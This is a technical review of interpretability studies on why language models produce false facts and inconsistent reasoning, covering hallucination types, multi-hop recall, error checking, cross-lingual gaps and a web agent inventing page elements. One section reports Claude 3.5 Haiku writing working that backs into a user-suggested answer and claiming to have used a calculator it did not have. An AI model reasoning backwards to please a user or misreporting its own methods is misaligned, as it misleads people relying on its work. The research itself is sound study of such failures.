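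Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and comparing how strongly the "known entity" features must fire before each copy answers. They would need to include many entities about which the model knows some facts but not others. If the penalty only made the model decline more often, it would reduce both false and true answers about these entities. If it produced a better mechanism, the model would distinguish the facts it knows from those it doesn't.

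## Are false facts produced by the same machinery as true ones?

Some false facts seem to be produced by the same machinery as true ones. When a language model gives a false fact about a well-known person, it sometimes follows the same steps it uses to recall a true one, but retrieves something it merely associates with that person. Other false facts have little to do with the person named in the prompt. If ordinary recall can produce a false answer, researchers who studied only correct answers may already have explained some of the errors they left out.

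### How a model recalls a true fact

The standard account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Their account has three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject at its last token (here "Music").
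2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at that last token read the enriched subject and extract the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

The researchers tested the first step by applying the logit lens at the subject's last token and counting how many of the top 50 words were related to the subject. In the later layers, nearly half were. Switching off a run of early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention. They tested how the information travels by stopping the prompt's last token from attending to the subject over several neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

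The evidence for the third step is less complete. For 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the model's final answer above every other token. For the remaining prompts, almost a third, attention did not visibly extract the answer. The first step may also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that models based on Qwen store facts more in attention than in MLPs.

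Geva and colleagues discarded wrong answers, but researchers could run their test for extraction on those too. The test compares the output of the attention layers with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true.

### Which false answers depend on the subject?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, extended this analysis to errors. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, using prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They then sorted the false answers by how much each one depended on the person:

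1. Record the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Block attention to the person's name and run the prompt again.
3. Measure how far the probabilities have moved, using *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a variant of KL divergence.
4. Compare the result with the average for correct answers.

If blocking the name changes the probabilities by more than that average, the false answer is an *associated hallucination*; otherwise it is an *unassociated hallucination*. Cheang and colleagues illustrate the first kind with the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but texts often mention him together with Chicago. In an unassociated hallucination, the model might give "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has no relevant knowledge. Birthplaces were not among the four kinds of fact in the data, so neither example is an experimental result.

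LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so only 16% of its false answers were associated. The share depends heavily on how well known the person is, measured by Wikipedia page views. For people in the least-viewed third of the popularity scale, 94% of all answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. For the most-viewed people, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up about 29% of the false answers. People probably ask about famous subjects more often than obscure ones, which would make associated errors more common in ordinary use than in this dataset.

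Inside the model, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. The activations at the person's name were about equally strong in both, and attention carried about as much information from the name to the end of the prompt. At layer 25, the final-token activations for different people had an average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions align) of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, compared with about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues suggest that when little information about the person reaches the final token, the activations there mostly reflect the prompts' shared wording.

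Part of this resemblance follows from the sorting method. The researchers classified errors as associated when blocking attention to the name changed the answer, so these errors were bound to depend on that attention. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. Those tests did not define the categories, but they are not fully independent of the test that did, because the same information passes through all three places. If an answer depends on reading the name, corrupting the name before the model reads it should change the answer too.

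The method shows only that a false answer depends on the name. It doesn't show that the model learned to connect the two, as the word "associated" implies. A model that had never encountered a family might still guess a Russian first name for the father because the surname looks Russian. The threshold is also an average, so many correct answers probably fall below it, along with some false answers that depend a good deal on the name.

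### Telling associated errors from correct answers

A stronger test is whether anything in the activations separates associated errors from correct answers, because the sorting method does not determine the result. Cheang and colleagues trained probes to do this and also tried two simpler signals. They scored each detector by *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

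| Signal (LLaMA-3-8B) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The answer's probability doesn't help detect associated errors, since the model typically assigns them as high a probability as correct answers. The best probe does better than chance, so the activations contain some information about whether the answer is true, but not enough to detect these errors reliably. At one typical setting, the probe caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the same setting caught 87% and wrongly flagged under 8% of correct answers.

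Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered falsely and to keep answering 1,000 it had answered correctly. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that had led to errors of that kind. Training and testing on associated errors instead gave a refusal rate of only 33%. The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly.

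Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the sorting problem by creating the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people and trained small models on profiles in which a surname predicted an attribute, such as birth city, with a set probability. If that probability is 90%, guessing from the surname is usually right, but the model will be confidently wrong about the exceptions. As the link grew stronger, probes and confidence measures became much worse at detecting false answers, and models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to a billion parameters did not help.

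They found a similar pattern in larger models answering real factual questions. The more often things named in the question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the more confident GPT-5 and three other models were. In the two models whose activations the researchers could examine, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest overlap. Shared articles are only a rough measure of what a model has learned to associate, but this result does not depend on how Cheang and colleagues sorted errors.

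### Missing facts and missed facts

An associated error could occur because the model never stored the true answer, or because it stored the answer but failed to retrieve it. Cheang and colleagues do not separate these cases. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to do so for Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. They applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token and checked whether the true answer ever ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary. If it never did, they attributed the error to *knowledge enrichment*, meaning that the early layers had retrieved too little about the subject. If it did, they attributed the error to *answer extraction*, meaning that later attention heads had failed to select the right answer from the retrieved information.

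By this measure, extraction failures caused 78% of Llama-2's errors and 70% of Pythia's, but only 33% of GPT-J's. To test the diagnosis, Yu and colleagues added noise to the subject until the model no longer clearly preferred its false answer, then copied single activations between the noisy and original runs. As expected, the early MLPs had the largest effect on enrichment errors and the late attention layers on extraction errors.

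In extraction errors, the false answer was usually tied more closely to the subject than the true one was. The researchers measured this by comparing the model's initial representations of each word, and the average score was 1.69 for false answers and 1.17 for true ones. These errors seem very similar to associated errors, but the two categories may not match. Associated errors are confident, whereas Yu and colleagues' averages show that the model was slightly less certain when making extraction errors than enrichment errors, although their text says the opposite.

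The 1% threshold is also loose. For Llama-2 it includes the top 320 tokens, and "France" might well be among them for many European subjects, even if the model had not stored the particular fact. Some apparent extraction failures could therefore be failures to store the fact.

Yu and colleagues used their diagnosis to fine-tune the models, training the early MLPs to favour the true answer and the late attention layers to favour it over the false one. On reworded questions, Llama-2 then corrected 47.6% of its original wrong answers and lost 4.5% of its right ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions corrected 41.8% and lost 17.7%. The diagnosis evidently helped to target the training. But because the training supplied the true answers, it could repair an error whether the model had lacked the fact or had stored it and failed to retrieve it.

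A more direct way to show that a model has stored a fact is to get it to state the fact. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 for the same fact in several wordings and compared the prompts that produced the right answer with those that didn't. The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. But when the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", the model continued with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

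Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the correct answer through the model's layers. For each kind of fact, they found the intermediate layer where the correct answer most often ranked first. At that layer, it ranked first in an average of 78% of the successful prompts but only 31% of the failed ones. So in most failures the model never retrieved the fact, though in some it did and later layers suppressed it. The wrong output rarely showed the sharp rise in the middle layers that marks successful recall, and typically became readable only in the last two layers.

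This looks like a failure to recall the fact rather than recall of a wrong one. A classifier could use such curves to detect errors with 88% accuracy, far better than Cheang and colleagues' probes did on associated errors. But almost half of the errors Jiang and colleagues checked by hand were evasive or irrelevant replies, like the one about Barrow. Such replies are probably easier to detect than a confident wrong name.

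Later work supports the distinction between missing and unretrieved facts. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that three models answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the surrounding instructions. About 4% to 14% of the answers became wrong, even when the changes were harmless. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after being told to be truthful. On one trivia dataset, steering the models towards correct answers fixed 13% to 21% of these errors, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the models had never answered correctly. The difference suggests that the distinction is real, though the low fix rate leaves most errors on known facts unexplained.

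In newer models, failed retrieval seems to be a larger problem than missing knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly.

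Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two tests, but as known only if the model correctly answered all four differently worded questions. Two of those four asked for the subject instead of the object. Even so, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found something similar with questions that ask a model to choose between two candidates. In one setting, for about 61% of a Claude model's errors, the model correctly answered a separate question about each candidate. It got both separate questions wrong for at most 5.5% of its errors.

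These later studies make it likely that many errors in current models involve facts the model has stored. But because they examine answers rather than circuits, they do not show that the errors come from the late attention layers, the source Yu and colleagues identified in older models.

### Do activations reveal whether an answer is true?

Cheang and colleagues' results appear to contradict *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a model's activations contain a lot of information about whether its answers are true. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on four models and found the strongest signal at the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, probes at these tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85 for a Mistral chat model and 0.83 for a Llama 3 one.

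The Mistral model also answered each question 30 times, and the probe chose among the answers. This improved accuracy, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points, on questions where the model mostly gave a wrong answer or gave no single answer consistently. So the activations can help identify the right answer even when the model usually gives a different one.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the errors are separated by type. When a dataset mixes two types of error, a detector's overall AUROC is the average of its scores on each, weighted by how common they are. Suppose a detector scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones, like Cheang and colleagues' last-token probes. If 16% of the errors were associated, as in their LLaMA data, its overall score would be

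0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

Anyone who saw only the 0.89 would conclude that the activations reveal truth quite well.

Orgad and colleagues' results point the same way. They sorted trivia questions by how the 30 answers varied, and trained probes to recognise each pattern. The probes were good at recognising questions on which the model gave many different answers (0.84 to 0.90), but poor at recognising those on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). A strong false association should produce a repeated wrong answer. The comparison is loose because these probes had to separate one pattern from all the others, not false answers from true ones.

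Orgad and colleagues do not claim to have found a universal signal for truth either. A probe trained on one kind of task, such as trivia, rarely beat a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities when tested on another kind. Probes carried over best between tasks that need similar skills.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) helps explain what the probes detect. The researchers blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question and checked whether a probe's classification of the answer changed. In some cases it did, so the probe had relied on information flowing from the question to the answer. These cases mostly involved popular subjects, and the model was more often right. In other cases the classification stayed the same, even when the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. These cases tended to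 involve obscure subjects.

A probe that relies on the flow from question to answer can detect whether the model recalled something about the subject. Such recall usually indicates a true answer, but errors that come from associations with the subject show the same flow. Luo and colleagues used the distinction to build detectors that raised the AUROC on one set of trivia questions from 0.78 to 0.83 for Llama-3-8B. They do not report how much of the gain, if any, came from confident false associations.

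Cheang and colleagues concentrated on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written its answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in the answer itself. When Orgad and colleagues moved the probe from the end of the question to the answer, AUROC for the Mistral model rose from 0.76 to 0.85. Associated errors might also be easier to detect in the answer. Testing answer-token probes on those errors alone would show whether they are.

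### When recall already explains the error

If a false answer comes from ordinary recall, explaining it may not require a separate failure mechanism. In an invented example, a model's associations with Obama add 6 to the logit of "Chicago" and 4 to that of "Honolulu". The words "was born in" add 1 to "Honolulu", and "worked as a community organiser in" adds 1 to "Chicago". The model then correctly says that Obama worked in Chicago, by 7 to 4, and wrongly says that he was born there, by 6 to 5. The same components produce both answers in the same way, so the account of correct recall also explains the error once researchers know how strong each association is and that the stronger one is wrong for this question.

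The errors in indirect object identification were different, because the published circuit lacked the heads that brought in information about the object. Under this account, known-entity features still help determine whether a model answers at all. Obama's name would presumably activate them whether or not the model recalled the right city.

Such an explanation still has to predict which facts the model will get wrong. The recall steps alone cannot do that, because nothing in them marks Chicago as false. Researchers would have to measure the competing associations and compare them with the facts. Shaowen Wang and colleagues came closest because they set the strength of the association in advance and could tell which people were exceptions to it.

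Repairs are also harder. Blocking attention to Obama's name might stop the model from saying that he was born in Chicago, but it would also disrupt true answers about him, so the break rate would be high. A precise repair would have to strengthen the link between his birth and Honolulu, or weaken its link to Chicago for that question alone.

Ordinary recall does not explain the unassociated errors, which made up 84% of LLaMA-3-8B's false answers. In these cases the model retrieves little about the person, so something else must determine which name or date it gives. It may give answers that commonly follow the prompt's wording, which would fit the clustering of its activations. Cheang and colleagues did not trace which components produce these answers.

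## Why do models reason inconsistently?

Models often reason inconsistently because information they have does not reach the right part of the computation in time. A model may know two facts but fail to combine them, or add two numbers correctly but accept a wrong sum. It may answer a question in English but not in Italian, or write out a calculation that merely leads to an answer the user suggested. Researchers have tested explanations for all these failures by changing activations. Other studies only predict which reasoning steps will be wrong, without showing why.

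### Combining two known facts

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" without writing down the intermediate step. In the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To test this chain, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

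The model also uses a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. Because of shortcuts like this one, a right answer does not prove that a model combined the two facts.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the chain fails. One of its prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon, the *bridge* between the two facts, and then retrieve his wife's name, Yoko Ono. To rule out shortcuts, the researchers discarded prompts that the model could still complete correctly without the song's title or without the word "performer". They counted a failure only if the model could state each fact separately but got the combined question wrong. They tested between 202 and 595 such failures in each of six models.

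When a model succeeds, it seems to work as follows:

1. In the early layers, it identifies Lennon at the token "Imagine".
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the later layers, the model retrieves "Yoko Ono".

Biran and colleagues suggest that the third step can fail because different layers store different facts. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that store the fact about his wife may already have run. They looked for this delay with *Patchscopes*, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But the delay was smaller in the other models, and in two of them the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

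*Back-patching* tests the explanation more directly. The researchers copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, then let the model continue. The earlier layers could then use information that the model had worked out too late the first time. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. At the last token, the most successful patches went from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

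However, the researchers counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. The figures are therefore upper limits, and some corrections may be due to chance. Biran and colleagues also report that 100% of the right answers stayed right, but they used the same generous criterion, so this figure does not measure how often right answers became wrong.

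### Repairing the bridge

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran a more controlled test. Shi recorded a model's activation for an entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", then inserted it into a question that described the country as "the country of citizenship of" some person, at the end of that phrase. Inserting the activation in the early to middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, which is 60–90% of the accuracy the models reached when the question named the country. Inserting it in late layers did not help.

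Models have particular trouble combining facts learned in later training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts after training on them, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Shi taught three models new facts about real entities, for example that a person had become a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat 97% to 100% of the new facts, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that used a new fact as an intermediate step, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. They correctly answered 51% to 54% when using facts they already had.

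In the retrained models, the activation at the bridge usually still resembled the old entity more than the new one. When Shi replaced it with the activation for the new entity, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from under 30% to about 55%. With the activation for the old entity or an unrelated one, accuracy was at most 20%. Shi also induced the error in models trained to represent the bridge correctly, where inserting the old entity's activation cut accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. This is much stronger evidence than back-patching provides, because it includes a comparison with the wrong entities and shows that changing the activation can both reduce errors and cause them.

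A training method based on this explanation raised accuracy on the combined questions to between 62% and 71%. But the models then got wrong 34% to 54% of the similar questions they had answered correctly before. That rate is high, though lower than the 58% to 74% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Does the model work through the facts in order?

The late-layer explanation assumes that a model finds the bridge before the answer. This may hold only for short chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions that combine up to four facts. With two facts, the bridge became readable before the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order in another trained model, with the transition between the two steps at layer 5. But on the four-fact questions in *Layer-Order Inversion*, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at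 the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject (layer 5.6).

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model recalls many related facts in its early layers, at several tokens, and selects among them in later layers. When Llama 3 8B or GPT-J knew each fact separately but failed the combined question, the early layers contained less information about the later facts, or the late layers did not make the answer stand out enough. The researchers observed these differences between successes and failures but did not remove them to see whether the answers improved. They argue that back-patching also fits their account, because it restores the recall of facts in early layers. If so, a successful back-patch does not show that the model found the bridge too late.

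Some models cannot combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably score above the 33.3% expected from guessing. They did not have to retrieve any stored facts, so a retrieval failure cannot explain this result.

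Larger models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports tests in which models had to immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three. Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

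Models can avoid much of the problem by writing down the bridge entity first. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, all of the model's layers are available to retrieve his wife's name.

### Accepting a wrong sum

Writing out the steps helps less if the model cannot recognise a mistake in them. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models simple word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. In some solutions, only the equation was wrong ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"). In others, the final answer repeated the error ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). The table shows how often the models both rejected a wrong solution and accepted the matching correct one.

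| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models could do the sums themselves with 100% accuracy. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B was almost perfect when the two numbers disagreed and almost always failed when they agreed, so it was evidently not checking the addition.

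Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the circuit using only solutions that contained a single error and that the model judged correctly. They found *consistency heads*, which attend strongly from a digit in the final answer to the corresponding digit in the equation when the two match. These heads compare the stated numbers with each other, not with the true sum. From this mechanism, found only on correct judgements, the researchers expected the models to miss errors that appeared in both the equation and the final answer, and the last column of the table confirms this.

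To test whether the heads influence the verdict, the researchers took the heads' attention patterns from a prompt in which the numbers disagreed, multiplied them by slightly more than 3, and patched them into a prompt with the same error in both places. All four models became much better at rejecting the solution. The heads evidently affect the verdict, but the intervention only adds a signal that the numbers disagree, without making the model check the sum. That signal might also make the model reject a correct solution.

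The models do not use their own result because they compute it too late. In most of them, a probe could read the correct sum only from the higher layers, while the consistency heads act in the lower and middle ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's activation from layer 22, at the first digit of the stated sum, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on single errors did not fall much. They used the same two layers for every prompt, whereas Biran and colleagues counted a success if any of hundreds of layer pairs worked. Two of the other three models also improved significantly.

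Phi-3-Mini also fits the explanation. It was the only model in which the probe often succeeded in the middle layers, and it caught the most repeated errors without help. All these results come from small models adding two single-digit numbers, so larger models may check their work differently.

### Right in English, wrong in Italian

A model can also answer the same question differently in different languages, much as it can get a sum right in one format and wrong in another. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, translated Biran and colleagues' questions into seven languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B. It got 23.0% right in English, 20.0% in Italian, 10.0% in Japanese and 8.8% in Hebrew. It failed most questions even in English, so most of its failures are not specific to one language. The researchers focused on questions that it answered correctly in English but not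 in another language, because it evidently has the facts for those.

One of these questions asks for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian. The researchers traced both answers using a gradient-based estimate of activation patching. They found neurons that represent the United States whether the question is in English, Chinese or Arabic. Four languages also share 70% of the ten most important attention heads. For the question about Faris, one shared head picks up information from the "America" neurons when the question is in English, but from the "Canada" neurons when it is in Italian. When the researchers strongly amplified the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" ones, the model answered "Washington" in Italian too.

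Chenghao Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to access it. This is plausible, but the intervention supplies the bridge, so it shows only that the rest of the computation works in Italian. The same intervention might well produce "Washington" for a Canadian actress. Part of the error also remains unexplained, because a model whose only mistake was to choose Canada should have answered "Ottawa".

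The researchers then trained only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. Average accuracy across the eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, and Japanese accuracy doubled to 20.3%. But training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised the average to 17.6%, about two thirds as large an improvement. English accuracy also rose, from 23.0% to 27.4%, and it is not obvious why a repair aimed at other languages would cause this. The training may have taught the model something more general about combining facts.

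Training the 40 heads had fewer side effects than training the whole model. Full fine-tuning improved Japanese slightly more, to 22.4%, but cut English accuracy to 12.3%. On tests of other abilities, the average score fell by 0.9 points after training the 40 heads and by 24.6 points after full fine-tuning. This is a good practical reason to train only a few heads, but it does not show that those heads caused the original errors.

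### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Besides failing to use information it has, a model can use information it should ignore, such as an answer suggested by the user. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The model cannot compute this cosine. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value, in radians, is about 0.755.

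The attribution graph traces the 0.8 to the user's suggestion. Features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activate a feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model consistently changed its working to reach the new one.

The model did not do this when it could calculate the answer. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, it worked out the root of 64 and, despite some second-guessing, always reached the right answer, whatever the user had suggested. When the researchers asked for the cosine without suggesting an answer, the model claimed to use a calculator it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model probably guessed, although the graph could have missed something.

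Unlike most explanations of model errors, this one both accounts for the exact wrong number and predicts how it will change with the suggestion. But it does not show why the model used the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to flattery or the use of hints are responsible, but attribution graphs do not explain attention. They also had a clear idea of what they were looking for, so their success does not show that the method would find such reasoning in an ordinary conversation.

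### Detecting wrong steps

Other researchers train classifiers to detect errors in written reasoning without first working out what went wrong. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1, examined a model trained on synthetic maths problems. Probes could predict some of the model's errors before it wrote the first step. Those errors probably began before the model started writing, so they were not just slips in carrying out a good plan. But a probe could also succeed by detecting that a problem is hard, and models can fail on hard problems for many reasons.

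Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to predict errors from attribution graphs:

1. They made an attribution graph for every step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning.
2. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected.
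3. They trained a classifier to tell right steps from wrong ones using these numbers.

The table compares the new classifier's AUROC with that of the best other method (guessing gives 0.5). The last column shows how many correct steps the classifier flags when it is set to catch 95% of the incorrect ones.

| Task | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, attribution graphs | Right steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
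| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 79% |
| School maths problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 80% |

The classifier beat every other method, including probes on the activations, on all three tasks. But if only 1% of arithmetic steps were wrong, it would flag about 39 correct steps for every wrong one it caught.

Zhao and colleagues also found no general sign of bad reasoning. Their classifier learned signs of error specific to each task. After training on arithmetic, it scored only 0.57 on the school maths problems. After training on those problems, it scored 0.46 on logic, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did much better, so the signs differ between tasks but do not conflict.

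The pattern of connections mattered least. When the researchers left out all measures of it, the arithmetic score fell from 0.92 to 0.91. The score fell to 0.88 without the measures of how active and influential the features were, and to 0.90 without a third group, which included the model's confidence in its next token. Such measures could reflect how hard a step is as well as a fault in it.

To find a cause, the researchers had to examine individual graphs. Asked to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero at this step, the model added 7 to get 21 and then reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by amplifying a feature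 that was too weak.

These repairs explain two errors much better than a suspicion score does, but they do not provide a fix rate or a break rate. Suppressing multiplication at every step would ruin the steps that need it. The repairs also do not explain why the multiplication feature became active too early.

### Reusing and skipping steps

Some reasoning errors may come from how a model's habits develop during training. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find routes through networks of linked points. The points can stand for people and the links for their relationships.

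In one experiment, the prompt listed the links that the model was allowed to use, all taken from a larger network of ten points. Early in training, the model often wrote routes using links that existed in the larger network but not in the prompt. Dai and colleagues call this *path reuse*. For example, a prompt might connect John to Kim and Kim to Scott, but the model goes directly from John to Scott because it has seen that link elsewhere. The model later learned to follow the prompt if it had enough varied data, but with only 0.1% of the available data, the errors persisted however long it trained.

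In another experiment, the model had to find routes from memory through networks of 1,000 points, divided into communities with more links within them than between them. It learned to do this almost perfectly, then got worse as training continued. In a network with 50 communities, accuracy fell from 97% to 85%, while in one with ten it fell only from 100% to 98%. The model increasingly left out intermediate points, a behavior the researchers call *path compression*. Its most common error was to jump to a point three links away.

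Dai and colleagues suggest that points that often appear near each other in the training routes become associated even if no link connects them. If a real link is rare enough, the association can outweigh it. Adding layers did not prevent the problem. The researchers saw similar omissions when they turned routes into short stories about people. Further training that rewarded valid links raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points, compared with about 20 for ordinary fine-tuning.

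This account predicts which kinds of error will appear and at what stage of training, but Dai and colleagues inferred it from the model's outputs. They did not identify components that store the false links or test what happens when those components are removed. Their models were also trained on the same routes many times, which probably encourages compression more than large language model training does.

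A language model can skip a reasoning step and still answer correctly. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin might be a compressed path that happens to be correct. Researchers could test this by making attribution graphs at several points in training. If compression creates such shortcuts, the direct connection from Dallas to Austin should strengthen during training relative to the one through Texas.

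## What makes failures harder to explain than successes?

Failures are harder to explain than successes because similar mistakes can have different causes, and because researchers often lack a matching correct run to compare them with. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, changing one name gives a nearly identical prompt with a different answer. Mistakes made during realistic work rarely have such a counterpart. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied most of the standard methods to one failure of this sort. The researchers could predict many of the errors and prevent most of them, but could only partly explain why the model made them.

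### A web agent that invents page elements

A web agent is a language model that operates websites one action at a time. Aghzal and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 tasks on live websites, with at most ten actions per task. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified description of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy an action from the list. The researchers counted any action not on the list as a hallucination. Of the 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinations, even though the prompt forbade them in capital letters.

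In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the CarMax website. It tried to type into a search box that was not among the available actions, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link. The same output would have been right on a page with a search box. In many of the errors, the model likewise named a missing element called "Search", "Explore" or "Find". When researchers applied the logit lens to these runs, these words became dominant between layers 21 and 27. The Chinese word for "search" often came first, at layer 24. The model apparently settles on a strategy and then names an element that would suit it, whether or not the page has one.

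A probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80. Probes did better when the model was starting to name the element, but by then it had written its thought and the type of action, which may already reveal the plan. The early probe might only be detecting pages where hallucination is likely.

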